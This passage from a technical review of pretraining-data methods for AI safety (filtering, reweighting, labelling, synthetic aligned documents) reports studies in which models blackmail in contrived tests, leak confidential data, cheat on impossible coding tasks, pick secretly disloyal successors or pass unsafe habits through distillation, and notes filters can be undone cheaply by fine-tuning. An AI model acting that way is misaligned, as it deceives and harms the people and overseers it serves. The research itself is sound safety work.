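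The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Training on deliberately false documents about the subject gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often increased the filtered models' scores.

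Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation of a document-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and less than 1/7,000 of the computation of a token-filtered model. These models were still small, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

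The UK AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. So the filter reduced performance mainly on viral proteins, and more in larger models. Fine-tuning reversed this effect for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

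This fits with *Deep Ignorance* better than it seems. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that paper's filter would also cost less than 100 dollars in computing for someone who already had the right data, so filtering can be ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the difficulty of getting the data, and note that WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. That difficulty offers little protection for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

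It isn't clear how the durability of filtering changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. *DETER* (2026) adds a method called suppression, which uses text from the unwanted subject during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later. In its largest models, filtering delayed the recovery of medical ability by 0.1 million tokens and suppression by 2.1 million. Both delays are small, as *DETER* notes.

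These weaknesses matter less for a model that people can only use through a company's interface, because the company controls who can retrain it. Companies use such filters but publish little about them. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. It also quotes Stella Biderman, a researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, saying that the labs "don't really tell you anything."

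### Errors that the filter adds

A filter can also change the data in ways unrelated to its target. OpenAI compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images almost exclusively of men.

The filter was meant to remove sexual and violent images, but it removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. This was probably because the dataset showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers may also have been biased. The team confirmed the imbalance by counting words in the captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes for hundreds of millions of images. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 percent and that of "man" by only 6 percent.

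OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed at higher rates. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, one-third of the remaining images are of dogs. Counting every dog image twice during training restores the balance.

Real images don't come in two neat groups, so the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and set

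weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so the image gets a weight of 4. The team deliberately kept the classifier simple so that it would recognize broad categories that had lost some of their members. A more powerful classifier might have learned exactly what the filter removes. After reweighting, "woman" was about 1 percent less frequent than in the original data and "man" about 1 percent more frequent.

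The same correction would help with the conversations in the previous section, where keeping only good replies reduced the share with mistaken users from a half to a sixth. Giving each remaining conversation with a mistaken user a weight of 5 brings the share back to a half. The model then trains on the difficult situation as often as before, now with good replies. But as with rare replies, weighting cannot restore a kind of example that is completely missing.

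### Why habits survive filtering

Filtering seems to work less reliably on bad behavior than on dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were not consistently safer, even after safety training, and were sometimes more vulnerable to attacks. Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering in 2023, as one of several ways to use a preference score in pretraining, and Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI.

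They suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A scientific fact is precise, and only a small part of the training data contains it. Once filtering removes those documents, the model can't work the fact out from the rest. A tendency such as rudeness or flattery doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from many mild examples. This hypothesis fits well with experiments on fine-tuning data.

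Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the most informative of these experiments in June 2026, studying three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, it blackmailed people in a highly contrived test scenario, and it expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. To find the source of these traits, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data, changing only the teacher, the model that had written the answers.

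The confusion about dates and the blackmail appeared after training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither appeared after training on the original Olmo answers, which other companies' models had written. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both cases, so the answers caused the difference.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both mentioned a date. The confusion about dates went away when the researchers replaced only Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, but stayed almost unchanged when they deleted the prompts instead. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

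Deleting an example does much less than replacing it, because a replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. The filtering formula from the previous section works only if each kind of prompt has some acceptable responses left. If a developer deletes every example of a situation, the data no longer determine what the model should do there, and it has to generalize from the remaining examples, all of which Gemini wrote in this experiment.

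The Gemini model trained on Olmo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail in many cases, only slightly less often than when it was trained on other teachers' answers, and took it least often when it did notice. A lack of capability therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why this model blackmailed less, although it probably is why Olmo itself almost never blackmails.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar effect in data for AI agents. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of agents using software tools. Some records included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. After fine-tuning, the rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a separate test rose from 4.6 to 24.9 percent. Removing every harmful action from the records before training only lowered the rate to 24.6 percent. The rate was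 15.5 percent when the model was trained on records that the same generator had written as harmless from the start, and 11 percent when it was trained on harmless records from a different generator.

So the effect came from something else in the records, with almost no measurable contribution from the harmful actions. However, all these rates come from a single test scenario, and the model showed no scheming in another set of tests, so the exact numbers may not apply to other situations.

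A stricter filter may not help either. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used a language model to recheck 1,200 agent records that had already passed a keyword filter, and the model found only one more to remove. The rate of unsafe behavior was 41.8 percent after this second check, compared with 35.5 percent before it. The increase is probably noise, because results varied greatly between training runs, but there is no sign of a decrease.

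### What carries the habit

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for the failure of its filters. Several of them attribute the failure to something other than the answers. Pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data could change it. The prompts might contain too little information about how to behave in the test situation, so that the model falls back on its pretraining. Some prompts might also push the model towards strange behavior regardless of the answers. In the experiment, changing only the answers removed both date confusion and blackmail, so none of these explanations can be the main cause for those two traits.

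Negative emotion, by contrast, decreased when the researchers switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's. After that, it hardly depended on the teacher, so changing the teacher to reduce this trait would probably have been wasted effort. The Olmo prompts may not cover how to respond to a user who keeps complaining, or Gemini's own data may contain frustrated answers that the Olmo prompts never elicit. The researchers didn't determine which explanation was correct.

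*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, in which researchers told a model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on them. The second model started naming the cat as its favorite animal. Its fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor any mention of cats, so a filter that looks for text about cats could not have prevented this.

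Limiting the teacher's choice of numbers isn't enough to stop the effect. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers fixed almost all the numbers in advance, leaving the teacher to choose only the commas, spacing, list length and where to stop. The trained models still differed depending on their teacher.

Subliminal learning is probably not why Google DeepMind's filters failed. It normally requires the two models to start from the same weights, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, and Dixit's models came from different companies. The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a model named the wolf in about 9 percent of its answers before training.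 After training, it did so in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with a blank prompt.

Two kinds of explanation remain. The simpler one is that some answers show the trait so mildly that the filter misses them, and the model generalizes from mild forms to obvious ones. The other is that the model learns to be the sort of assistant that would have written all of its training answers. If such an assistant would also doubt the date, the model doubts it too. The model might recognize this assistant as Gemini from descriptions in its pretraining data, or infer the assistant's character from the fine-tuning answers alone.

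The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, confusion about dates rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Both explanations would predict this, though the researchers read it as mild support for an inferred character. Blackmail increased with fewer Gemini answers than date confusion did, and answers to 89 prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, were enough. The three traits also behaved differently, so the model can't have learned only to be more or less like Gemini overall.

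A developer can act on the result without knowing which explanation is right. If an assistant gives in to mistaken users, deleting the conversations in which it does so removes only the visible cases, and the same teacher wrote the rest. It would be better to keep the prompts from those conversations and have a teacher without the habit answer them. Such a teacher may not exist yet, but Google DeepMind suggests that reinforcement learning could produce one, and its answers would then pass the better behavior on to later models.

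## Weighting or labelling the data by preference score

If every available teacher has the habit, the developer still has alternatives to deleting the bad examples. The developer can keep every example and make the model learn more from the good ones. The developer can also label each piece of text as good or bad, train on all of it, and ask for the good kind when the model is in use. Either way, the model still sees the difficult situations and learns facts and grammar from text that shows behavior nobody wants it to copy.

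### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed the weighting method for robot arms. An arm can usually move its hand along a given path in many ways, and they wanted the one that strayed least from a default set of motor commands. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller with some random noise, and record each situation, action and reward.
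2. Turn each reward into a positive weight that grows exponentially with the reward, and divide the weights by their total.
3. Fit a new controller that predicts the recorded actions from the situations, counting each example according to its weight.
4. Return to step 1 with the new controller.

Step 3 uses the weighted imitation loss from before, here for an action a in situation s with reward r:

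−exp(r/β) × ln policy(a | s)

(The formula in the original paper has a minus sign inside the exponential, so r acts as a cost there.) Peters and Schaal also let the algorithm adjust the steepness of the weights during training, which made learning four times as fast in a small test problem. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of practice, using almost the same commands as a mathematical solution. An arm with seven joints needed about six hours and traced the figure almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

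For text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is what comes next. A pretraining corpus is fixed, so the developer scores it once and carries out steps 2 and 3 without returning to step 1.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression is the version in which Peng and colleagues subtract the average reward in each situation before computing the weights. They train a second predictor, V(s), to estimate that average from the recorded behavior. The difference between the actual reward R and this estimate is called the advantage. Each round of training has two parts, with the losses

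(R − V(s))² for the predictor

−exp((R − V(s))/β) × ln policy(a | s) for the policy

Suppose the usual reward is 0.1 in a hard situation and 0.9 in an easy one. At β = 0.5, an action with a reward of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.2 in the hard situation and 0.45 in the easy one. Reward-weighted regression would give it the same weight in both.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot scored 5,067 with advantage weights and 181 with reward weights. A simulated humanoid learning a cartwheel scored 0.78 with advantage weights and 0.03 with reward weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods scored 0.86 on an easier task, making a simulated dog trot. Subtracting the expected reward explains only part of the gap, because the method with advantage weights also reused data from earlier rounds.

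Another of their experiments is closer to pretraining. The algorithm learned only from fixed recordings of another controller's behavior, and the resulting policies did as well as that controller or better.

### When the reward depends on luck

Both methods exponentiate the reward, so they favor actions with uncertain rewards, as the strict Bayesian reading of RLHF does. Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer, which every rater scores at 1, or a provocative one, which half of the raters score at 1.8 and the other half at 0. The provocative answer has a lower mean score, 0.9. But if one randomly chosen rater scores each example, at β = 1 the plain answers get a weight of 2.72 and the provocative ones get either 6.05 or 1, which averages 3.52. Training on these weights makes the model more provocative. At β = 0.25, the average weight of a provocative answer is 12 times that of a plain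 one.

If an action's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its average weight is the same as if it always received its mean reward plus σ²/(2β). Halving β therefore doubles this bonus for variable rewards.

Filtering by outcome has a similar problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, one of which always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 come from the gamble. A model that imitates those runs gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

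The developer has to remove the part of the reward that the action didn't cause. Subtracting the expected reward, V(s), doesn't help here, because it is the same for both of the assistant's answers. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) gives a way to split a result into the usual result, the effect of the agent's choices, and the effect of chance. Paster and colleagues instead group runs by what the agent did and use each group's average reward. On the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 out of 1. For the assistant, it would be enough to average several people's scores for each answer before taking the exponential.

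Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using a single outcome biases their weights, but found that it worked well enough in practice. This may be because the movement simulators they used have little randomness, which Paster and colleagues note is true of such benchmarks.

Using the reward itself as the weight, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, avoids the problem because an action's average weight then equals its average reward. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation with such weights can't lower the expected reward. The improvement may be tiny, though. If a policy chooses two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, one round of imitation closes only 1 percent of the gap to the best policy. Setting a high threshold for success speeds up improvement, but Russo shows that a very high threshold favors actions with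 volatile results over actions with good average results.

This matters when the score comes from a single rater, from how a user happened to reply, or from events outside the conversation, but not when a program scores the text itself, because the same text then always gets the same score.

### The cost of strong weighting

Even with perfectly reliable scores, very uneven weights waste data. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

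effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 10 of 100 documents have a reward of 1 and the other 90 have a reward of 0, then at β = 1 the 10 have a weight of 2.72 each and the 90 have a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to 117.2 and their squares add up to 163.9, so the effective sample size is 117.2²/163.9, or about 84.

| β | Weight of a good document | Share of total weight on good documents | Effective sample size |
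|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 11% | 99.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 84 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 42 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% | 14 |

At β = 1 the developer loses little data, but more than three-quarters of the weight remains on the documents with no reward. At β = 0.25 most of the weight is on the rewarded documents, but the model learns from the equivalent of 14 documents, compared with 10 if the developer filtered out the 90 with no reward.

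Capping the weights is a compromise. Peng and colleagues capped theirs at 20. In this example at β = 0.25, that cap raises the effective sample size to 21 but lowers the good documents' share to 69 percent. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05, so any action that beat expectations by 0.15 or more reached the cap.

A large corpus can tolerate such losses better than a small one. With the same proportions and β = 0.25, a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens would still be equivalent to about 450 million tokens, though that is small for pretraining.

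### Conditional training and unlikelihood training

Labels avoid this cost, because every document keeps its full weight. Researchers had already used labels to control the topic and style of generated text when Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied them to preferences in pretraining. Their version of conditional training works as follows:

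1. Score every segment of the corpus, which means every sentence of prose or every line of code.
2. Put a marker meaning "good" before each segment that reaches a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the others.
3. Train the model on the labelled text with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
4. When the model is in use, start its text with the good marker and set the probability of the bad marker to zero.

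Labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. Leaving a random 1 percent of segments unlabelled slightly improved the model's general abilities, probably because ordinary text has no labels.

In theory, a model that learned the labelled data perfectly would write after a good marker as if the bad segments had been filtered out of its training data. The advantage over filtering is that the model also learns from the bad segments. For example, a conversation in which the assistant gives in to a mistaken user can teach the model how users express mistaken beliefs, while the label distinguishes the assistant's reply from the kind the developer will ask for.

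However, labels inherit the errors of the classifier that assigns them. If the classifier misses mild flattery, it labels that flattery as good, and the model may generalize from it much as Google DeepMind's models did from filtered data. The model also keeps the ability to write bad text, so labels are a poor way to deal with dangerous knowledge.

Unlikelihood training uses the scores more directly. Segments above the threshold get the ordinary loss. For each token in the other segments, the loss is

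−α × ln(1 − policy(token))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a model that gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, and lowering the probability to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.1. The formula penalizes every token in a bad segment, including harmless words such as "the", and it contains no information about what the model should write instead.

### The 2023 pretraining experiment

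Korbak and colleagues compared these methods by training language models from scratch. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for a model of that size. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. A classifier trained on people's judgments scored offensiveness. Automatic detectors scored personal information and code style by counting violations per character.

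For each task, they trained one model by ordinary imitation and one with each of five methods: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. They then scored 4,096 samples from each model with the same tool that had scored its training data. To measure general ability, they ran standard tests and estimated how far each model's distribution was from GPT-3's, a much larger model.

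Conditional training gave the best results overall. It reduced the average toxicity of samples to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. It was the only method that never did worse than another method on both preference score and closeness to GPT-3 in the same task. Filtering came first or second on preference score in every task and beat conditional training on code style, but it moved the models furthest from GPT-3 for personal information and code. However, measuring closeness to GPT-3 favors models trained the way GPT-3 was, and filtering was the only method to match ordinary training on one test of whether code works.

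Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. Both regression methods improved the preference scores only slightly and seemed to damage general ability.

The researchers also used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would provoke bad output. Models trained with conditional training or filtering were generally the most robust, except on toxicity, where unlikelihood training did best. But for every model, further rounds kept finding prompts that provoked worse output, with no sign of levelling off.

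### How uneven the weights were

The regression results don't settle how well weighting can work, because the settings reported in the appendix limited how much the weights could differ. For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, so it ranged from −1 to 0, and β was 1. A sentence with a toxicity probability of 1 therefore still had exp(−1), or 37 percent, of the weight of a sentence with a probability of 0. Such weights can make toxic sentences at most 2.7 times rarer, whereas conditional training reduced average toxicity by a factor of almost 13. To make the most toxic sentences 13 times rarer, β would have to be about 0.4.

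For personal information, reward-weighted regression gave clean and violating sentences nearly equal weights. A 50-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.02, so with a β of 10 it had 99.8 percent of the weight of a clean one. A tenfold difference would have required a β less than a thousandth as large. Advantage-weighted regression used a β of 0.1 on this task, which would still give the sentence 82 percent of the weight of a clean one in the same context. Under reward-weighted regression, the weights for code style were also nearly equal, because β was again 10 and violations were counted per character.

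Korbak and colleagues chose these values through a search, so stronger weights may have done worse. But they published only the winning values of β, and the models they reported on had hardly any preference weighting.

The damage to general ability has another possible explanation. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and then ran the tests. The batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update.

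| Training method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE average, toxicity | GLUE average, personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |

With the same number of tokens, a batch 16 times as large means a sixteenth as many updates. An untrained network scores 53.4 after the same fine-tuning, so the reward-weighted toxicity model gained little from its pretraining. On the personal information task, where every method used batches of 64, both regression methods scored close to ordinary training. The large batches may therefore explain much of the damage on the toxicity task, though the search selected those batch sizes too.

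So the experiment is good evidence for labelling and filtering, but only weak evidence against weighting. A fair test would need a β based on the actual spread of the rewards, a reported effective sample size, and the same batch size throughout.

### Pretraining compared with late fine-tuning

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it was enough to introduce preferences late. They took the ordinary models after 50 or 90 percent of pretraining and trained them on the remaining data with each of the five methods. On personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, where lower is better. The best late runs scored 0.0018 with 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning and 0.0023 with about 300 million. It took ten rounds of attack to make the model trained with labels from the start as bad as a late-trained model was after one.

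Even the shorter fine-tuning run used 10 percent of the training data, far more than developers usually use for that stage. However, the models trained with labels from the start also got more labelled text, 3.3 billion tokens compared with 1.6 billion or 300 million, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because adding the two new markers to a trained model made it worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run.

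The study lacks the most important comparison, with RLHF. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues report that they tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. In their blog post, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they instead say that supervised fine-tuning made for a fairer comparison. Either way, the study shows that pretraining with preferences beat late supervised fine-tuning on small models, but not that it beats RLHF that works.

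The post predicts that pretraining with preferences will probably need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, but might reduce the amount of RLHF needed afterwards. It suggests that the results occur because learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior, but says there isn't strong evidence for this.

### Larger studies of labelled pretraining

Google used labels in PaLM 2, a much larger model. According to Korbak and colleagues, the model got good results on toxicity with labels in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

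*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a marker for potentially unsafe content at random positions in harmful text, where it makes up 5 percent of the length. Safe text never contains the marker. The model learns to predict the marker along with the rest of the text. During generation, a procedure called Safe Beam Search extends several possible continuations at once and discards those after which the marker is likely to come next. This gives the model a built-in harm detector, but generating text this way takes more computation.

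Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested different starting times for these interventions in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text at first and adding the warning markers, rewritten versions of harmful documents, and examples of refusals after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. They trained another model only on safe text, which amounts to filtering.

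With Safe Beam Search, models were safest when training included the markers from the start. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the change came after 20 or 60 percent of training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, starting at 0 or 20 percent worked best. Average scores on general abilities ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 percent, and the earliest start scored highest.

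These results support keeping some record of harmful text in the data, as Korbak and colleagues recommended, but they complicate the advice to begin at once. They also don't isolate the effect of the labels under ordinary sampling, because the rewritten documents and refusals were introduced at the same time. Safe Beam Search depends directly on the markers, so its results are more informative about them.

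A good-or-bad label has two further limitations. If the developer's preferences change, somebody has to relabel the corpus and train again. The label is also a token in the text, so later user text can outweigh it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) addresses both problems by replacing the two labels with 844 descriptions of content and style, derived from patterns in another model's internal activations. For each segment of the training text, the model receives some descriptions that apply and some that don't. A separate part of the network processes these descriptions, and the part that generates text can use them but can't change them.

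In use, the model predicts the descriptions for its next segment unless the operator sets them, so a developer can decide what to ask for after pretraining. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way and found that it was easier to steer than comparable open models were using prompts or activation changes. It also kept to its settings under attacks that defeated those methods. A 400-million-parameter version outperformed a conventional model of the same size trained with the same recipe. These tests show that the model follows its settings, but the operator still has to know which settings produce the behavior people want.

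## Adding documents that describe good conduct

Filtering, weighting and labelling all rely on existing text, so they help little if a corpus rarely shows an assistant behaving well in some situation. A developer can instead write new text in which AI systems behave as they should, and add it to the training data.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 conversations with mistaken users, and the assistant gives in to 900 of them. A filter that removes 80 percent of the bad conversations and none of the good ones raises the share in which the assistant corrects the user from 10 to 36 percent. Adding 900 new conversations with corrections instead raises it to 53 percent. Adding documents has the largest effect on rare behavior. If the assistant finds the exact step where a student went wrong in one reply out of 1,000, adding nine more such replies makes this behavior about ten times as common. By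 the earlier exchange rate, that is equivalent to 2.3β of reward.

These calculations assume that the new text looks like the conversations the model will later have. Most of the documents researchers have added are articles, reports and stories about AI systems, so the model has to apply what it learned about other AIs to its own replies. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on how well this works.

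### Producing the documents

Anthropic has published the most detailed recipe. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how they generate documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. With the choices that other teams also had to make, the procedure is:

1. Write a specification of the wanted conduct, or a set of scenarios that each offer a good and a bad action.
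2. Have a language model list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each type into subtypes. This gives several thousand subtypes.
3. Have the model draft several documents for each subtype. Give every draft to a fresh copy of the model to rewrite against the specification, then score the results and discard those that conflict with it.
4. Choose the stage of training and the share of tokens, and mix the documents with ordinary text.
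5. Post-train the model, preferably with some demonstrations of the same conduct.
6. Test it in situations that neither the documents nor the demonstrations cover, next to a model that had the same training without the documents.

In step 3, Anthropic tells the model not to invent people or events, because the trained model might later repeat them as facts. It also asks for some neutral and critical documents among the favorable ones.

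A set of documents can teach a model something silly even if each one looks reasonable. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an example from training Gemini 3 Flash this way. The team wrote conversations in which the model asks for clarification of vague questions, and the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Many of the team's early documents also had the same plot, in which a character criticizes Gemini and then realizes that Gemini was right. The team now has a language model look for recurring patterns in batches of documents and count them, which takes less effort than discovering the problem after training.

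The same team worked on midtraining for many weeks without a positive result, and often damaged the model's abilities. It got better results later, when it started from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one and used a specification that explained how to weigh the traits against each other. It didn't test these changes separately. For developers on a budget, the team recommends saving the best model for the rewriting step.

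The documents also raise a worry about honesty. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could recognize them as fabrications, since nothing else in its training data refers to them, and come to distrust the people who trained it. A reply suggests telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites work in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. These results are reassuring about current models, but the worry is about more capable ones.

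### Stories about AI in pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI between models. Their test has 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

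The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. In these documents, an AI in a similar situation takes one of the two actions, and the text explains why the AI rejected the other. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

The model trained with no added documents chose the misaligned action on 45 percent of the article questions. Adding documents about aligned AIs, at about 1 percent of the training tokens, lowered the rate to 9 percent. Removing most text about AI without adding anything lowered it only to 31 percent. On the textbook questions the three rates were 40, 6 and 22 percent, so the effect was not limited to the scenarios in the documents. Going from 45 to 9 percent multiplies the odds of the aligned action by about 8, the same factor that a reward lead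 of 2.1β produces at the RLHF optimum.

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions. The last column gives results with a system prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the training data | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with system prompt |
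|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| Aligned documents in a final 1 billion tokens | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 42 |
| Misaligned documents in a final 1 billion tokens | 74 | 46 | 43 |

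Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. It also made the models trained on aligned documents worse, by 4 points when the documents appeared throughout training and by 14 to 18 points when they were added late. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic content and misuse, while the test covers deception and power-seeking.

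Adding the documents at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A developer can therefore try a set of documents on an existing base model without repeating the full training run, which cost about $35,000 even at this small size. Adding documents throughout lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49 to 45 percent, while adding them at the end lowered it to 47 percent.

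Surprisingly, the model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the baseline, at 21 percent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target, as earlier work on toxic text had found. But this model's rate had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, while its share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for the drop, and because they trained only one model per condition, it may be a quirk of one run. Adding the same documents late made the final model worse, which is a good reason not to add them deliberately.

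The documents also resemble the test. A reader of Tice and colleagues' online summary suspected that this resemblance explains much of their effect, since two sets of fiction about good AIs had done much worse. One set retold classic novels with a kind AI companion added. Tice and colleagues agree that the resemblance may be the main reason the documents did better. Their other explanations are that most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, and that a model this small may be unable to generalize from a friendly companion to a decision about deceiving its developers.

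### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of these documents on a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI made three versions from one pretrained model. It trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many misaligned ones, with no ordinary text mixed in. The third skipped this step. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar questions. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or amplified the effect.

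The three versions ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. They were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The aligned and misaligned versions mostly tied in seven chat tests, but the aligned version did better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version without documents on all seven tests. In the agent tests, which checked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

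If the model had copied the conduct in its documents, the misaligned version should have done worse than the one with no documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learned good behavior faster during reinforcement learning. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' strange result. OpenAI didn't rule out the less welcome possibility that models trained on many documents about misbehaving AIs are better at detecting when they are being tested. In that case, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

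### Explaining the demonstrations

Anthropic's experiments combine documents with demonstrations. Demonstrations often fit several principles, and a developer can use documents to say which one is meant.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One attributed them to valuing affordability and the other to a fondness for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American opinions on economics and culture. The conversations fit both explanations equally well, so they couldn't favor either one, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

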